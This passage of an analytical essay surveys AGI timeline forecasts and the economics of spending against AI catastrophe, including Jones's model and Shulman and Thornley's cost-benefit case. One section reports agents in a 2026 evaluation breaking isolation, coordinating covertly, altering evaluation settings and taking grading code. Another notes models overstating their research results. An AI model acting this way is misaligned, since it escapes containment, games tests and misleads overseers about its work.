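Over a five-year period, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. Volunteers who choose to forecast AGI probably follow AI more closely than most people, and may share the same enthusiasms. One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology. The reader said that two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs, and had said "not in our lifetimes". The reader added that the physicists might not know the latest AI, and that people in technology might not realize how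 hard physics is.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace, who studied Szilárd's warnings, also ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers. She and her colleagues approached people who had presented work at leading academic conferences, so respondents were chosen for their research rather than for an interest in forecasting. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

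Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI. A year later, the median was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and seems the most likely cause of such large shifts in one year.

The exact dates are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job too, yet the researchers put the second milestone decades after the first, so few of them can have had a settled view about both. They also disagreed widely, and the combined forecast ranged from years to centuries.

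In early 2026 this was still the most recent large survey of experts, according to Sarma and colleagues. The 2047 figure therefore reflects what researchers thought in 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and not how they would answer after seeing the models of 2026. Forecasts that take those models into account come only from individuals and small groups, many of whom already worry about AI.

### Ord's case for a wide forecast

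Ord thinks people should spread their expectations for when transformative AI will arrive over many years, instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His threshold for "transformative" is high enough that an AI meeting it could take over the world if it had the wrong aims.

Ord gives two reasons for keeping a wide range of dates. Informed people from many fields still disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly everybody outside it is wrong. The experts are also very uncertain themselves. In 2023 the forecasters Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal.

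Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is well known for expecting AGI soon. In March 2026 his most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he saw only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divided this forecast by American presidential term:

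| When it arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for an outcome with about a one-in-three chance. Ord's own forecast is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval that runs from three years to 100 years. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July, he still described transformative AI as likely a decade away.

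Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat expert uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that possible. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. He thinks it probably won't until transformative AI has nearly arrived, when only crude, hurried responses will be left.

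He puts the chance of transformative AI at about 10 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2038. Under the lead-time model, a protection that takes three years would have had about a 10 percent chance of coming too late if people had started it when he wrote, and a 50 percent chance if they had waited nine years first.

The weaker part of Ord's argument is the step from disagreement to a wide forecast. When people disagree, some of them must be wrong, but their views don't necessarily deserve equal weight. An expert who stopped following AI in 2023 widens the range of opinion without adding much information. One commenter replying to Ord said that giving weight to other people's views had made their median later but had also raised their probability for very short timelines.

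### What AI could do by late 2026

Much of the evidence on speed is newer than Ord's essay. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every environment when the test launched in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top of the scale. On ARC-AGI-3, models came close to the top in eight months. Some of that speed may come from developers working towards a famous test, and the 30-point gap between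 Astra's two scores shows that results depend heavily on the software around a model.

Mathematical results don't depend on anyone's choice of test. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out.

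Mathematical proofs are unusual, though, because a computer can check them. Research on AI itself is often harder to judge, and the results there are mixed. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an attempt to get two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

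In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Sarma and colleagues had earlier suggested that people with long timelines would have to revise their assumptions if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Leading work isn't quite the same as substantially automating it, but the increase over six months is very large.

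### METR's report from inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

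Human researchers still directed the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings and noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This fits with Epoch AI's experiment. A model may be an extremely productive assistant and still be poor at thinking of new methods. Forecasters call the missing ability *research taste*, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and much of the disagreement about the next two years is over how soon AI will acquire it.

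Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

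Employees who used the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. There are good reasons to discount that number. If it measured useful research, progress should have more than doubled. METR (2026) had also learned from its own experiments that such impressions are unreliable. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 19 percent longer on their tasks. In a later study, programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. The true gain may have been much larger, because the study tended to miss the programmers and tasks that AI could help most. Anthropic likewise concedes, in *When AI builds itself*, that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain.

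By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the model abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed several forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, had published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its old rate. (If the total is about 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large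 by November at less than 4 percent.

All of them now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. These forecasts replace the figures Ord took from Kokotajlo in March.

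Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most of their estimates fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. A straight-line projection of recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. Projecting the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent pace proves temporary, most of the estimates will be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also call their explanation of why the old model failed highly preliminary.

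In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports a still more alarming view from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind learning from human feedback, who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it depends on something dramatic happening in 2027.

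All these forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In September 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If companies do slow down, the forecasts could turn out wrong even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.

### Who has been wrong before

Predictions of imminent AGI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely. With only months left, that judgment looks sound, since people still direct the most important research at Anthropic.

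*AI 2027* is a less clear case, because its critics and many of its readers took the title as a prediction. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and other members of the team had later dates, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved later by the end of 2025, and they have moved earlier since:

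| Published | Milestone | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI starts improving itself explosively | 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI takes over all coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI takes over all coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI takes over all AI research | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI takes over all AI research | 2027 |

The milestones in the table differ, so only neighbouring rows that share a milestone are strictly comparable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Newspapers reported this as doomsayers pushing back the end of the world. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed more than a year of that delay. Someone who read only one of these forecasts would have been misled about how stable they are. But every date in the table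 is within five years of the forecast's publication, so none of the revisions supported the view that the problem can be left to a later generation.

Sceptics have made large errors too. In one forecasting exercise, superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. The example comes from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the campaigning site If Anyone Builds It, and campaigners have every reason to choose a striking example. A forecaster who gives many things a 2 percent chance should expect a few of them to happen. People who worry about AI have also underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

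Nobody has a complete list of these forecasts and their results. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable. In the cases above, people tended to underestimate how soon AI would pass a particular test and to overestimate how soon it would replace human workers generally. The sample is small and unsystematic, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if it takes a long time to get from having a capability to using it to change the world.

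### The case for slower change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the strongest argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of the models.

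A hospital, for example, might buy a program that diagnoses illness better than its doctors do. The hospital would still have to connect the program to patients' records, decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade patients to accept the results. A better model the following year would not speed up most of this work. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, on the "enormous inertia" of the real world. He thought AI would need many more practical skills before a scenario like *AI 2027* could happen.

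Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. The proofs and Epoch AI's experiment fit this description. If the gap persists, a model could keep solving famous problems while making only a modest difference to a business, ministry or laboratory that needs judgment about what to do next.

This is a good reason to doubt that most office work will disappear in 2027, but a weaker reason to think that the danger is distant, because AI companies can use their own models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured were internal. The public had never used them, but Anthropic's researchers had access as soon as the models worked. If AI learns to do the remaining parts of AI research, its abilities could grow a great deal before the average hospital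 has finished its first AI contract. What happens after that is less certain, because an AI trying to affect the physical world would still need factories, money and people's cooperation, and some of the inertia that slows hospitals might slow it too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in during OpenAI's own security evaluation shows that AI can cause trouble well before it is widely adopted. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

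This is a loss of control in a plain sense. The agents got past barriers meant to contain them, coordinated in a way their operators hadn't planned, and damaged the security of a company that had no part in the test. It is also a small version of what Russell fears. The goal of getting a good score was enough to make breaking into somebody else's computers useful, without anyone giving the agents a wish for power or a hatred of people. People who call all loss-of-control risk speculative therefore have to specify which part of it they mean.

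The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Newport had a fair point that companies could choose not to run agents with such weak limits. Wanting to know how a test is scored is also very different from wanting to stay in control permanently. The agents didn't have to survive a determined effort by governments and companies to shut them down, as an AI would have to do to threaten everyone. Harm at that scale would require much greater abilities, and probably also a goal that the AI kept pursuing after people had noticed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

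## How much concern a given risk justifies

Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing that. Under the averted-loss reading of the proportionality principle, they should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. To apply that rule, they need to put a dollar value on lives, as governments already do.

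The *value of a statistical life* is the dollar figure a government places on small reductions in the risk of death, about $10 million per life saved in the United States. Economists estimate it from what people pay for smoke alarms and airbags, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

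In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this price to AI. He starts by calculating that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than the country's annual GDP per person, about $85,000. He also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit it. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, and people may give up more to limit a disease that is already filling hospitals than to avoid a danger nobody has seen.

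### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical American who divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes only once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The person wants to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*,

where *c* is consumption, *x* is spending on safety, and the two add up to the person's income. The first term, u(*c*), is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption during the period. The probability of extinction is δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if everyone survives, and β discounts it slightly because it lies in the future.

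An extra dollar for safety takes a little away from the first term and makes the second a little more likely. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equally well either way. Jones rearranges that condition into

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years' worth.

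For a rough estimate, he assumes low values: 1 percent more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, and the risk is 1 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP. This estimate counts only the interests of people alive today.

The full model needs a curve that relates spending to risk. Jones assumes that half of the 1 percent risk would remain however much people spent, and that each year's worth of GDP spent would halve the rest. The first would therefore bring the total risk down to 0.75 percent, and the second to 0.625 percent. With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

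If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the figure falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, it falls to 5.9 percent. Spending should be 16.9 percent of GDP a year for a danger five years away and 10.2 percent for one 20 years away, partly because the cost can be spread over more years.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent and the share of that risk that could be removed, from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. A government also has to set one budget without knowing which inputs are correct, and the average of the best budgets across all runs may not be the best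 single budget.

### Ten years of payments

The 15.8 percent figure is too high given the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending that share of GDP each year for ten years would total 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This would lower the risk by about 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person, so people would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them.

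The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his equation treats the income of the whole ten-year period as one unit, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. Counting all ten divides the benefit side of the equation by ten, which reduces the best level of spending at his baseline to zero. The rough estimate has the same problem. Its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, which is about 0.18 percent a year when spread over a decade.

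The table shows the equation solved both ways for a danger ten years away. The figures in the middle column for risks up to 2 percent are from Jones, and the rest are new calculations from his equation.

| Risk with no spending | Best spending per year, Jones's equation | Best spending per year, all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
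| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Once the full cost is counted, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and either level of risk would still justify spending a larger share of GDP than most countries spend on defence. But his claim that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify heavy spending, even for purely selfish people, no longer follows from his baseline.

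It could still be true, because the baseline is pessimistic about how much spending reduces the risk. With American GDP at about $31 trillion a year, the first $10 billion would lower the chance of extinction by only about one in 900,000 on Jones's curve. If early spending were about two and a half times as effective as that, some of it would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent with all ten years counted. Whether a country should spend nothing or hundreds of billions of dollars therefore depends on a guess about how effective the spending would be. Nobody has measured this, and Jones doesn't claim to have.

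### Why effort does not simply scale with the threat

The zeros in the table come from a condition that Jones states separately. Spending should be zero if

effectiveness over the period × willingness to pay < 1.

Willingness to pay, the amount people would give to remove all of the removable risk, is 60 percent of a year's GDP at his baseline. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that risk, and there are ten years of spending, so effectiveness over the period is 0.5 × 10. Multiplying the two gives 3, and spending is worthwhile because the product is above 1. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, willingness to pay falls to 6 percent of a year's GDP and the product to 0.3, so the best budget is nothing. Counting the full cost removes the factor of ten, which makes the product 0.3 even at the baseline.

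In this model, the first dollar does the most good, so if it removes less than a dollar's worth of expected loss, every later dollar does too, and the best budget is zero. The exact solution to Jones's equation puts the threshold for spending at a risk of about 0.24 percent, or 2.4 percent with the full cost counted. Above the threshold, the best budget rises quickly and then levels off. In the middle column, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises it by less than half.

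The advice to "worry in proportion to the threat" can mislead if taken literally. Someone who thinks the danger is a tenth as likely as Hubinger does should not necessarily want a tenth of the budget, since the right amount might be nothing or nearly as much as Hubinger would want. Two people can also apply the same rule to slightly different estimates and reach opposite conclusions if the threshold for acting falls between them.

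A real threshold is probably less sharp than this one. Jones's curve assumes that the first billion dollars and the tenth are about equally effective, but in practice a few cheap measures may be far more effective than the rest. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it could make sense to fund only those few.

### When the danger is decades away

Jones accounts for how far off a danger is by reducing the value of the life at stake. His typical American is 40 years old and has 40 years left to live. Surviving a danger that comes in ten years gains this person 30 years of life, while surviving one that comes in 35 years gains only five. The latest danger Jones considers is 20 years away, but one can apply the same equation to later dates. The right-hand column below uses a risk of 10 percent because a risk of 1 percent gives zero at every date when the full cost is counted.

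| Years until the danger | 1% risk, Jones's equation | 10% risk, every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP a year | 28.3% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

A 40-year-old who cares only about living longer has almost no reason to pay for protection against a danger 40 years away, however probable it is. Discounting has little to do with this, since a rate of 1 percent a year reduces the value of a future benefit by only about a quarter over 30 years. But Jones's equation implies that a 20-year-old with 60 years to live should want to spend 7.1 percent of GDP a year on protection against a 1 percent risk 40 years away.

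For dates that remote, the case depends on people who are now young or not yet born, and on how much older people care about them. Jones tests a modest version of this concern, in which the future population counts as much as the present one. This assumption triples the value at stake and raises the baseline budget from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, or from zero to about 2.7 percent with the full cost counted.

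Ordinary selfish economics thus gives some support to Ng's remark about later centuries. But the remark is hard to apply to current forecasts, because Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, when most people now living should still be alive. The model also ignores lead time, since a dollar reduces the risk equally well whenever people spend it. If a protection took 30 years to build, the middle-aged would have to start paying for something that mainly their children would use.

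### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Governments use the value of a statistical life to assess road barriers and pollution limits, but seldom to assess risks to civilisation. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies it to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. The paper starts from Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 10 percent for AI. Combined and spread evenly over ten decades, these estimates give each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

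They then list measures that the American government could take, such as developing vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and paying for research on AI safety and governance. They think that all of this would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

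1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying.
2. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
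5. If the whole benefit comes ten years from now, a discount of 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures pass a cost-benefit test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80 percent of the years of life they would save belong to Americans alive today, which accounts for $517 billion of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with that figure and a more usual value of life and discount rate, they get benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

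AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion of the itemised costs, which total about $320 billion. The largest item is protection against pandemics, which has a separate justification. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. That estimate can draw on the historical frequency of such pandemics, about one a century. There is no similar record for AI catastrophes, so a reader could accept most of the $400 billion and reject the part for AI.

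We can still work out what the AI part would have to achieve. With the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If the risk from AI over the decade is around 1 percent, the money would have to remove a 650th of that risk. This seems achievable with a hundredfold increase on what governments spent on AI safety a few years ago, but that is a judgment about plausibility. Shulman and Thornley rely on a similar judgment to defend their own estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and say that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but doesn't add evidence for it.

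Their estimate is also far more optimistic than Jones's. On his curve, $400 billion would cut the risk by less than 0.005 points, about a twentieth of their figure. Only part of the difference arises because they count several dangers and he counts one. Both estimates are informed guesses, and a factor of 20 could easily determine whether the investment is worthwhile.

### Astronomical numbers of future people

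Many people who worry about extinction think these calculations leave out most of what is at stake. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Bostrom and Ord have argued similarly. Suppose 10 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 million lives on average, more than almost any health programme could.

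Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to concern for future people, but they think this argument leads to conclusions too extreme for a democracy to act on. If future lives count for that much, a government should accept enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, whose residents would stay cut off from the world in case they had to rebuild it. Voters would remove a government that did this. An ordinary cost-benefit policy would be easier to adopt, and they think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much, since it would already fund the best measures. They would let citizens decide how much to give for anything beyond that. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion, which they think would be enough to pay for extensive refuges.

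The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the belief that extinction is quite likely this century undermines a conclusion often drawn from it, that preventing extinction has astronomical value. He grants that future people count fully and that one should maximise expected value.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If people survive this century, they gain its value and a chance at all the later ones, and together these are worth *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent per century, for example, survival is worth five centuries. Now suppose that some action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

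*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk means there is more to prevent but, in exact proportion, less future to protect. At a risk of 20 percent, the reduction raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries. At 1 percent, it raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, but the future it protects is worth 100 centuries.

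Eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. If 10 billion people are alive throughout, that century contains a trillion years of life, so removing a millionth of the risk would still be worth a million years. But this limits the argument from vast numbers, because removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth one year of one person's life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty could easily be worth more.

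He tries several ways of escaping this result. One is to assume that each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now has ten times the value of the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half a century if the risk is 20 percent, and 50 centuries if it is 0.2 percent. Another is to assume that an action removes a tenth of the risk in every century for ever. At 20 percent, that is worth only five-ninths of a century. In both cases, removing a tenth of the risk is worth less the higher one thinks the risk is.

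#### The time of perils

One assumption does restore very large values. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Survival then opens up a long and safe future. Thorstad calculates what removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous time:

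| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

For a high risk now to justify great concern, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

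Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become much safer. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains why wisdom should cut the risk many times over. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all risks combined. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that nations tend to leave protecting the whole world to one another.

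His challenge is incomplete for AGI, though, because in a footnote he sets aside the idea that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other risks. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect something like that. They think there will be a single transition that goes well or badly, and that a good outcome would be hard to undo. Jones's model likewise has one danger followed by safety. But it's possible that each new generation of AI would bring the danger back, and that powerful AI would make other weapons easier to build, in which case surviving the first dangerous decade would not make the future safe.

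Someone who is unsure how long the peril will last or how low the risk will later fall may still calculate a large expected value. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent, that possibility alone adds 16 centuries to the expected value. Under Thorstad's argument, the stakes can therefore still be astronomical, but they depend on a guess about risks thousands of years from now. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today.

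### Other catastrophes and later dollars

Jones asks what people should pay to avoid one catastrophe, but they face several. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society cannot judge each prevention project in isolation. Even if preventing any one catastrophe would be worth the cost, preventing all of them might not be.

How much spending a risk justifies depends partly on what else has to be paid for. If AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change each justified 15.8 percent of GDP, the total would be 63 percent. On the curve that Jones uses for satisfaction, the next dollar would matter four times as much to people who had already given up half of their income, so a project that was worthwhile by itself might no longer be. Unless a government compares all its projects together, the order in which it considers them could then decide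 which ones it pays for.

Jones notes that other dangers also reduce the value of averting an AI catastrophe, since a person saved from AI may die in a pandemic instead. He thinks this effect is small as long as the other risks are small. Affordability is also a minor problem at the scale Shulman and Thornley propose, because $400 billion over a decade is a little over 0.1 percent of American GDP for that period. It becomes a serious problem only for budgets as large as those in Jones's model.

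Diminishing returns matter even among measures against a single danger. In an example with invented numbers, Shulman and Thornley give an engineered pathogen a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point, though the cost of that second measure would be unchanged.

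AI safety may well follow the same pattern. If companies trained models that never tried to escape, better containment would prevent less harm, and if containment were better, such training would prevent less. But some measures only work together. A test that reveals dangerous behaviour does little good unless someone has the authority to stop the model's release. Spending on the first of two such measures would seem to achieve nothing, and spending on the second would then seem to achieve a lot, which a smooth curve like Jones's can't show.

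### What people spend now

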